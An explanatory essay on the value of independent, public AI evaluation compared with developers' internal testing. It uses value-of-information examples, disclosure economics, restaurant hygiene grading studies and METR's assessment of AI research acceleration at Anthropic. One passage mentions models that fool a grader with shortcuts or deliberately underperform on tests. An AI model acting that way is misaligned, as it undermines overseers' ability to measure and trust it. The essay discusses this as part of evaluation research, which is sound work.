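# What independent public AI evaluation adds when developers already test their own models

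## What do AI developers measure, and what can outsiders see?

AI evaluation means measuring what an AI model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers, the companies that train and deploy AI models, evaluate their models throughout development and publish some of the results at release. Universities, non-profit groups, government institutes and commercial firms test many of the same models from outside. They nearly always know less than the developer, because the developer built the model and decides who else may use it and when. This gap matters most with frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, because both insiders and outsiders understand the newest of these models least.

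### A test, a score and a harness

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by nearly fifty researchers for outside inspection of AI companies, defines evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it, so interviewing a safety team counts as well as testing a model. It uses verification more narrowly, to mean confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training.

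The most familiar measurement tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Suppose a benchmark has 200 short programming problems, each with a hidden set of checks that a correct program passes. A model that solves 130 of them scores 65%. The score depends on the model and on the harness, which is the software, tools and settings the tester uses to run the model. In this first run, the harness allowed a single attempt at each problem and no chance to try out the code. If the same model could run its programs and fix its mistakes, it might solve 160 problems, or 80%. Someone who saw the two scores in different places could easily think they came from a weaker and a stronger model.

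Internal evaluation is a developer's testing of its own models, whether or not it shares the results. An independent evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. A public measurement is an evaluation whose results anyone can read, even if the tasks stay secret.

### What a developer has to work with

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, describes internal risk assessment as a two-stage process. The developer first tests whether a model has reached some threshold of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

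Some internal measurements cover more than a single model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a February 2026 risk report by the developer Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes unpublished evidence from Anthropic that included its own suites of AI-research tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how its staff used the models.

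Developers can also test related models besides the one they sell. Brundage and colleagues list snapshots from different points in training, research models that never leave the company, previews for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public gets. By testing these, the developer learns what is coming and how fast ability is rising from one snapshot to the next. An outsider can measure the flagship product perfectly and still miss a riskier model that the company's own staff use every day.

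The developer also has versions of the model with few or no safeguards. A commercial model will probably refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, but the refusal doesn't show whether it could have given a correct answer. A "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, will answer, so the developer can measure that ability directly. The developer can also switch filters on and off to learn how much protection each one adds.

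Reasoning traces are the working notes that many models write before they answer. Developers can read them to examine whether a model solved a problem as intended, found a shortcut that fooled the grader, or deliberately did badly. Brundage and colleagues expect deliberate underperformance to become more likely as models grow more capable, which would make final answers less reliable as evidence on their own. A high score may also reflect memorization if the benchmark's problems were in the training data, and anyone who holds that data can search it for them.

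Usage logs, incident records and complaints show a developer what people, including criminals, actually do with a model. Outsiders see little of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study that the state's governor requested, cites an index that scored 14 major developers on their openness in 2024. The average score was 32% for where training data came from and 15% for what happened to models after release, which was the lowest of any area.

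A company can also ask its staff what happened when a model was released, including whether the people named in its written policy approved it. Outsiders can interview staff only if the company agrees. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, the deepest outside assessments they knew of had included one staff interview. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) counts roughly 15 interviews in a single METR study at Anthropic that ended in October 2026.

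Developers have the computing power to repeat each task many times, try several harnesses and test every snapshot. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors work with a fraction of the developer's computing budget, staff and tools, and seldom have more than a few weeks, often only days. They also face very low usage limits, faults that show up only hours into a run, and updates during a test that spoil the earlier results. Some providers substitute a weaker model when their servers are busy and don't disclose it, so the tester does not know which model produced the score.

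### How far outsiders get

Brundage and colleagues divide outside assessments by whether the assessor sees non-public information. Academic research on a publicly available product does not require such information, nor does a customer's trial before a purchase. They consider this work valuable and easier to do on a large scale, but argue that what is visible from outside can mislead. They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for assessment with deep access to confidential material. Their reasoning starts from the problem that readers have cause to doubt a company's statements about itself, even though the company can draw on everything it knows, while an outsider with no conflict of interest is more credible but has less information.

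Most outsiders have the public model and nothing more. They send it inputs and read the outputs, which researchers call black-box access. Even this is not secure. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers' terms of service often forbid safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for independent testers. (Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Outsiders can then run, alter and dissect the model as they like.)

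Some evaluators get access to a model before release. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before launch and found safety problems that the developers then addressed before releasing them. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks. Some can only query the model, while others also get its reasoning traces or a helpful-only version. In a 2026 exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and let METR test models from inside the companies, with access to reasoning traces.

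A developer can also give an evaluator a confidential report on why it considers the risk from its models low, and the evaluator judges the argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions planned for publication, so METR could comment on whether the cuts were reasonable. This kind of review is limited to what the developer chose to write down. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they call the result "relatively lightweight".

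The deepest access outside evaluators have had so far is similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that such evaluators, unlike others, could watch a model take shape in training, follow the decisions about it, and talk to employees directly. It added that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

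These levels don't always build on each other, since someone who reads a confidential report may never use the model, and someone with early access may never see a memo. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat depth of access to the model separately from access to everything around it. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings to the black-box minimum, and white-box access includes the weights and internal activity. They put training data, source code, logs and documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box". In December 2025, outsiders saw very little of any of these.

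Outside evaluators have begun to get more access, but unevenly. METR reviewed two sections of the same August 2026 Anthropic report within about two weeks of each other. For one review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report. For the other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators had a private version of the report and a large body of other unpublished data.

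### What reaches the reader

Evaluators may see more than they publish. They can release four parts of an evaluation separately: the result, the method (the harness, the number of attempts, how the testers chose the tasks), the tasks themselves, and the grading software or scoring guide. In the programming example, the tester could publish only the "65%" result. A reader who also has the method can judge what that number means. Publishing the tasks and the grader lets readers run the test on another model, but it also lets them train a model to pass it, which is a reason to keep both private.

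Repeating a test exactly requires, among other things, a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring guide, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Even then, the model may not answer the same way twice. Repeats are still useful because, in the Forum's experience, they often expose mistakes in the original test or scores that change a lot when the wording changes slightly. An otherwise full report can also leave out evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

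External, independent and public evaluation are different things, though people tend to confuse them. An evaluation is external if the tester is outside the developer, independent if the tester has no stake in the outcome and does not rely on the developer's goodwill, and public if anyone can read the result. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's properties and risks, is public but neither external nor independent. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models and published what they found, which was external and public, but the two companies are competitors. In its 2026 exercise with four developers, METR wrote a private report for each company as well as a public one, so part of that work was external and independent but not public. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved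 know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them, so readers cannot tell how independent they were.

Independence is also a matter of degree. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it accepts model access and usage credits from companies it evaluates. Anthropic's condition is that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it. Bommasani and colleagues apply a stricter standard, requiring freedom from commercial and contractual entanglement, and they class contractors who test for a developer as second parties.

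In their account, true third parties also have the advantages of scale and diversity. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs or hires to do it, and people from other places and professions notice what a developer's rather uniform teams overlook. These advantages belong mainly to people who have access only to the public model. Six evaluators in Anthropic's offices can instead examine a model in more depth, but few people do this kind of work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have probably a few hundred full-time staff in all working on frontier safety evaluation.

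AI developers have the unreleased models, logs, staff and computers, so they have the least need for outside measurements. Who, then, benefits when an outsider with fewer resources repeats a developer's measurement and publishes the result? The answer matters because publication may have downsides, chiefly faster AI development and help to competitors. One proposed benefit is that governments and the public learn something they would not otherwise have known. Another is that outside measurement checks developers' claims about their own products. It may also provide common measures for comparing models from companies whose internal tests differ.

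## How can the added value of a public measurement be estimated?

All three proposed benefits depend on counterfactual value, which is the difference between what happens when a measurement is published and what would have happened without it. Suppose an evaluator shows that a new model can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. If the developer reported the same finding in its system card a week earlier, and people believed it, the evaluator's careful work changes almost nothing. If the system card claimed the opposite, the same work could be very valuable.

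Economists measure such differences by the value of information, which is how much better decisions turn out, on average, because someone has a finding before making them. In an invented example, a government must decide whether to restrict a new model that has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous. Restricting the model causes a loss of 20 units whether or not it is dangerous, because people lose a useful product. Allowing it causes a loss of 100 if it is dangerous and none if it is safe. Without a test, allowing the model would cause an average loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the government restricts it and accepts the loss of 20. It would allow the model only if it put the probability of danger below 0.2, the point at which both choices have the same average loss.

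Now add a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Over 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Safe | 70 | 630 | 700 |

About 79% of the flagged models are dangerous, so the government restricts them. Fewer than 5% of the cleared models are dangerous, so it allows those. The restrictions cause a loss of 340 × 20 = 6,800, and allowing 30 dangerous models causes a loss of 30 × 100 = 3,000, for an average of 9.8 per model. Without the test, the average loss would be 20, so the test is worth 20 − 9.8 = 10.2 per model. A perfect test would reduce the loss to 6 and be worth 14.

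A finding has this kind of value only if it could change what someone does. If only 2% of models were dangerous, the government would allow them all by default. A flag from the same test would raise the probability of danger to about 16%, still below the 20% at which restriction becomes worthwhile, so the government would allow the flagged models too. The test would therefore add no value, even though it would be as accurate as before.

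### From gain to net value

Publishing a measurement also has costs, so the quantity to estimate is:

*Net value = gain from better decisions − acceleration cost − false reassurance − cost of the work*

The gain counts only the improvement over what people would have known anyway. Acceleration cost is the harm done if the publication makes AI development go faster than it otherwise would, and the published figures comparing it with the benefit are guesses. False reassurance is the extra harm that follows when people trust a clean result more than it deserves, for example when a government reads "passed the test" as "safe" and stops monitoring the model after release. It excludes the 30 dangerous models that the test missed, because the 9.8 already includes them.

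Besides money for salaries and computing, the work takes up the time of specialist evaluators, who are scarce. A team that takes three months to repeat a developer's test can't use those months to test for something the developer never looked for.

The gain can be well below the 10.2 in the example for several reasons. The developer might have published the finding anyway, or another evaluator might have reached it. The finding may come too late, since nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. It may also reach only people who can't act on it.

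Suppose there is a 40% chance that the developer would have disclosed the result and been believed and, if not, a 25% chance that another evaluator would have found it. Suppose also that the finding has a 50% chance of arriving in time and a 60% chance of reaching someone able and willing to act. The expected gain is then 10.2 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 1.4. Each discount removes no more than half the value, but together they remove more than 85%.

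Real cases are more complicated than this multiplication. An alarming result that any competent tester would find is less likely to be new, but governments are more likely to act on it. Publishing first can also add value, even if someone else would eventually have found the same result. If an evaluator publishes four months before the next one would have, the added value is four months of better decisions.

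### Would the developer have said it anyway?

The discount for what the developer would have disclosed anyway is probably the most contentious. A well-known economic theory suggests it should be very large. According to this theory, sellers reveal even bad news about their products when no law requires it, because buyers take silence as a sign of something worse.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie about the number but may keep quiet or be vague. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same logic, "at least six" must mean exactly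 six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so might as well state the true number.

Suppose five developers have all run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and customers pay more for a safer model. If all five stay silent, customers assume each scored the average of 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average among the silent developers then drops to 30, so the one with 50 publishes. That lowers the average to 20, so the one with 30 publishes too, and customers can infer that the last developer scored 10. Economists call this step-by-step disclosure unravelling. If it worked this well for AI, an outsider who exposed a developer's unpublished results would add nothing, because everyone would already have guessed them.

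In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who may conceal any of his data but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

Both proofs rest on strong assumptions. Grossman considers only claims that anyone can easily check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond, and sets aside claims like a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. A developer's statement that its unreleased, helpful-only model failed to plan an attack is closer to the doctor's boast, because outsiders don't have that model. If nobody can catch a false claim, the developer that scored 10 can also announce a 90, and readers learn little from the announcement of the developer that really scored 90.

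When a quality is hard to verify, Grossman's remedy is for the seller to offer a warranty on something easy to observe later, such as whether a car breaks down. A developer could likewise accept liability for harm its model causes. But a warranty works less well when the harm is hard to trace to a particular model or is more than the company could pay for.

Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Milgrom notes that the full-disclosure result assumes the buyer can verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Otherwise, a silent seller may simply have nothing to report. Suppose test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and half of all developers haven't run the test. A developer that has a score will hide it if it is below what customers expect from a silent company. Here customers expect about 41, the weighted average of the untested developers,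 who would average 50 if tested, and the hiders, who average about 21, so developers scoring under 41 stay silent. Even if nine in ten developers had run the test, those scoring under 24 would still hide their scores. Outsiders seldom know which tests a developer ran or on which snapshots, so this problem seems especially relevant to AI.

Readers' limited attention is another problem. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data, so the salesman shows the most favourable pieces. Similarly, a developer with 200 internal results would show the best ten if readers would absorb only ten. Sensible readers would assume that the other 190 are no better than the worst one shown, but they couldn't tell how much worse those results are.

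The theory also assumes that buyers agree on which news is good. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when a product has several attributes and customers want different things, a firm may not disclose its quality, high or low, even if disclosure is free. AI models fit this description, since great skill at finding software flaws is good news for a security company but bad news for a government worried about hackers. In the theory, the pressure to disclose comes from paying customers, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who never bought it.

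*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that unravelling was incomplete even in a setting close to the theory's ideal. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, began asking restaurants before each routine hygiene inspection whether they wanted a letter grade posted on the county's website. Restaurants that declined were labelled "not participating", but their detailed inspection results still went online, so a determined diner could work out the missing grade. Restaurants accepted the grade in only 58% of about 65,000 inspections, and 49% of those that declined would have earned an A.

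Not disclosing a grade in Maricopa was thus a poor guide to a restaurant's quality. Within the A range, the cleanest restaurants were less likely to disclose than the slightly worse ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were showing that they didn't need the grade. Unlike in the theory, restaurants had to choose whether to disclose before they knew their result. But Bederson and colleagues point to similar gaps in disclosure on salad-dressing labels and about car rollover risks and medical mistakes, and observe that disclosure is typically incomplete until a government requires it or threatens to.

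A developer's silence therefore carries some information, but far less than the theory predicts. Unverifiable claims from developers are a larger worry.

### When the developer reports its own test

The government in the earlier example faces the same decision, but now the developer runs the test. The developer always reports clean results as clean. It admits bad results only some of the time and otherwise reports them as clean too. The government can't see individual results, but it knows how often the developer admits bad ones.

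Suppose the developer admits to 80% of the flagged models. Of the 340 flagged in every 1,000, it admits to 272 and reports the other 68 as clean, although 54 of those are dangerous. With the 30 that the test missed, 84 of the 728 models reported as clean are dangerous. That is 11.5%, below the 20% threshold, so the government still allows models with a clean report. It loses 272 × 20 = 5,440 from restrictions and 84 × 100 = 8,400 from the dangerous models it allows, or 13.8 per model. An outsider who exposed the true test results would bring the loss back to 9.8 per model, an added value of 4.0.

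At 50% honesty, 165 of the 830 models reported clean are dangerous (19.9%), so the government only just allows them. The expected loss is 19.9, nearly the same as with no test, and exposing the true results would reduce it by 10.1. Below about 49.5% honesty, the government would do better to ignore the developer's reports and restrict every model, for a loss of 20, so the value of exposure never rises above 10.2.

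A government that believed every clean report would fare worse. If the developer never admitted a bad result, the government would allow all 1,000 models, with an average loss of 30 per model. That is 10 more than if there had been no test, and the increase is due entirely to false reassurance.

If the developer is instead completely honest, and an independent evaluator adds a second test of the same quality whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, the two tests disagree on 180 of the 1,000 models. Their results cancel out for those models, so the probability of danger returns to 0.3 and the government restricts them. The expected loss falls from 9.8 to 8.9, so the second test adds only 0.9.

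Outside evaluators usually run their own tests instead of disclosing the developer's, and they often have less access to the model than the developer does. The table therefore includes a weaker outside test, which catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones.

| Share of bad results the developer admits | Expected cost with its report alone | Added by exposing its true results | Added by an equally good outside test | Added by a weaker outside test |
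|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 19.9 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 6.6 |

The weaker test adds nothing to an honest developer's report because it never changes the decision. If the developer clears a model and the weaker test flags it, the probability of danger is only about 14%, and the government allows the model anyway. If the developer hides half its bad results, the same test is worth 6.6, whereas replacing an honest developer's test with a perfect one would save only 3.8. In this example, the added value depends more on the credibility of the developer's report than on the accuracy of the test, so an evaluator with limited access can be very useful if people have good reason to doubt the developer.

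That lesson depends on the example's assumptions. The government knows how often the developer reports honestly, whereas real governments would mostly have to learn this from outside checks. The developer hides bad results at random, but a real one might be most likely to hide the worst ones. The two tests also make unrelated mistakes. If both used the same weak method to draw out a model's abilities, they would miss the same dangerous models, and the outside tests would add less. Finally, the example assumes that the government is free to act and does so in time, and its figures leave out acceleration and every other harm from publishing.

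Perhaps the most important assumption is that the test is fixed. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion*, a prosecutor must report an investigation in full but can still sway the judge by choosing how to investigate. A developer could similarly choose a test that never flags a safe model and catches only about 42% of dangerous ones, then report every result honestly. Of 1,000 models, the test flags 125. The remaining 875 include 175 dangerous ones, which is exactly 20%, so the government has no reason to restrict them. The government's average loss is 20 per model, the same as with no test. But the developer now gets 87.5% of its models through, when the government would otherwise have restricted them all. Because the developer can gain this much by choosing the test's accuracy, an outsider may add as much by examining the choice of test as by checking the reported result.

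Evaluators may also change what developers report. In the example, each extra percentage point of honesty is worth about 0.2, as long as the government still acts on the reports. If the risk of exposure moved a developer from admitting 80% of its bad results to admitting 95%, that alone would be worth 3.0. This gain would be very hard to observe, because the evaluator's publication would agree with the developer's more honest report and might look redundant.

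### What restaurant grades did in Los Angeles

Nobody has figures like these for real publications. A simpler product with far better data shows how hard they would be to get. In January 1998 Los Angeles County started giving restaurants a hygiene grade to put in the window. The county had already inspected restaurants for many years, but now customers could see the result at the door. This makes the case a fairly close parallel to publishing a test that insiders already run.

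*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) estimates what the restaurant grade cards changed. The county introduced the cards soon after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens in November 1997, so restaurants had little time to prepare. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Cities within the county made display compulsory on different dates, and until then restaurants could choose whether to show the card. The paper combines every inspection from 1996 to 1998 with the tax records of 13,544 restaurants and with hospital admissions across California.

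Compulsory hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, and voluntary ones raised them by 3.9%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene did. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by about 0.7% at those with a B and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Customers clearly noticed the grades, which gave owners a reason to want better ones.

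Higher scores may not mean cleaner kitchens, though. After the cards arrived, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely explanation was that inspectors overlooked a violation to spare a restaurant a B. So they turned to hospital admissions for illnesses that people nearly always catch from food, which inspectors couldn't influence. These admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998, while they rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards cut food-related admissions by 20% and voluntary cards by 13%.

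Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the 20% illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had believed the finding too. They planned to use hospital admissions as a main outcome in a randomised trial of grading near Seattle, but grew suspicious when they calculated that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect there.

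They reproduced the original result and then gathered more data, including hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports going back to 1964. The longer record showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It struck the south of the state, peaked around 1994 and apparently came mainly from one large egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so it covered only the decline. Cases kept falling across Southern California as egg producers improved their safety practices, and Los Angeles happened to introduce its cards near the end of that decline. In 1998 the salmonella rate dropped by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

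Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model on the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had changed its grading that year, but the model showed a fall of roughly a quarter, about the same as for Los Angeles in their version of the data. They also found that the model wrongly forced food-related illnesses and other digestive illnesses to follow the same trend outside Los Angeles, although one was falling and the other rising. After they corrected this error and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the estimated effect of compulsory cards was zero. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue.

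In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California. They agreed that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene there as well. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers 55,000 square miles and that illness had been falling since 1994. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, which inspectors visited once or twice a year, so any benefit should have appeared in the city first and spread slowly. Instead, the drop appeared everywhere at once, in the first quarter of 1998.

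The outbreak seems a much better explanation for the fall in illness than the cards, though the cards may still have had some effect on health. The corrected estimate is zero, but its margin of error is wide enough to include a 15% reduction, and in a working-paper version Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the improved designs could miss even substantial effects. The findings on scores and revenue still stand, though it is unclear how much of the rise in scores came from lenient inspectors. The grades were meant to reduce illness, but that effect was much harder to measure than the reactions of customers and restaurants.

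The added value is harder to estimate for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, there is no equivalent of a hospital register to count the harms their models cause, and the worst of those harms would be rare or unprecedented. Evaluations also tend to come out at the same time as new models, new safeguards and press coverage, any of which could explain a change in a developer's behaviour. Random assignment can get around such problems, as it did in an experiment that changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid, but it needs many similar companies. For AI, a more realistic approach is to examine each published evaluation separately and find out what was already public, whether the developer's own account differed, and whether anyone with the power to act then did something they had not already planned.

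## Does independent measurement tell governments and the public anything new?

In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If a company uses its models to build better ones, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, and dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. Outsiders can see very little of this, but Anthropic had been discussing it in public for months, so this is a fairly hard test of whether an independent publication adds anything.

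### How METR made its estimate

Four METR staff led the assessment, which took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time from 12 August to 29 October. Park (2026), *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, a detailed summary in Korean, lists what Anthropic gave them: benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each stage, and the company's forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR had to request each item separately, and Anthropic refused a few requests it considered too sensitive.

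*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The team therefore contributed an independent analysis of Anthropic's measurements but ran no tests of its own on those models. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on 22 October and published a shorter version, with Anthropic's redactions, on 5 November.

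METR defines acceleration as the ratio of two growth rates, so an acceleration of 2 means that a company now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The main evidence that readers can see is AECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 1.9.

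Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This conclusion covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the index result. The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the possible error in each model's score. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the same scores, and Brinsa reports that most of these fitted the data about equally well.

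The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's two explanations were that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier figures, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The figure of 1.9 therefore depends a good deal on which models METR includes.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up for many reasons, such as hiring more people, buying more computers or finding a better training method. To isolate the effect of AI, METR needed to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed in October 2026 without help from AI, which nobody can observe. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

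On the simplest reading of that guess, AI accounts for about 11 of the 14 extra index points a year, so without AI the index would still have risen by about 18 points a year, slightly faster than before. METR thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first changed, and that AI's contribution grew later.

The interviews gave mixed support. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and most of METR's own reasons for the 80% are redacted. The figure is therefore best treated as the judgment of a few informed people.

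METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### What the unreleased models changed

People outside Anthropic had been looking for an acceleration since at least April, when Epoch AI published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It compared four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

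Some of the other outside evidence was indirect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the total had increased. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and OpenAI's three- or fourfold.

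A similar doubt applied to Anthropic's public models. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a family of models larger and much more capable than Opus, its earlier flagship family. A jump like this can look like a faster pace of progress. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year. If one unusually large model adds a single jump of 14 points, the index gains 29 points that year, the same as if the pace had nearly doubled. The difference appears only in the following year, when the index gains 15 points if the jump was a one-off and 29 if the pace has changed.

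In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it defensible to read the public models' scores as showing a single jump. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) The unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend, because their scores kept climbing steeply after Mythos. METR plotted each unreleased model at the date when most Anthropic employees could first use it.

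A mixture of the two explanations still fits the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos matched the data quite well if the slope also rose afterwards, to 1.63 times its earlier value. If so, Anthropic did speed up, but by less than the headline figure.

The unreleased models also showed how far public models lag behind. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 index points. That is roughly two months of progress at 29 points a year, and would have been four months at the earlier rate of 15.

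The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, after METR's report, that the unreleased models weren't needed to detect Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025, because Epoch AI's ordinary index already shows it. OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's later doubling might therefore reflect the same change in training method a year later, with little help from AI research assistants.

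This explanation is consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but it differs on what has sustained the pace since. A reader can't tell from the graph which is right, because either a new training method or AI assistance could produce the same slope. METR had interviews and internal measurements that bear on the cause, so its judgment deserves some weight. But an outsider who favours the other explanation has little published evidence to draw on.

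### Who was surprised

One way to tell whether a publication contained news is to compare it with what well-informed people expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who makes detailed forecasts of AI progress, had expected an acceleration by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. They thought progress depends heavily on computing power and new ideas get harder to find, so a doubling would require an enormous increase in other inputs.

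In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, so this is an expert's reaction to the public text. However, Cotra works at METR and had more reason than most people to trust the team.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, only slightly changed an already gloomy view and was surprised that so many others were surprised. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying loudly for months that their private information pointed to rapid acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that if an outsider reaches the same conclusion from the same information, nobody who listened to the insiders should need to change their mind.

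### How much Anthropic had already disclosed

Anthropic had indeed published a good deal:

| Disclosure | What Anthropic reported | What readers still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier system card | Heavy users of AI on its staff felt about twice as productive (the median answer) | A measure other than staff's own impressions |
| Blog post, by early July 2026 | Contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 | The effect on research |
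| Risk report, August | AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The doubts in the private version |
| Company figures, September | An index of how far AI had automated its research | An outside check |
| Recent system cards | Accelerations of at least 1.5 and of about 1.7 | The newest unreleased models |
| Share-sale filing, early November | It "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration | The evidence for this |

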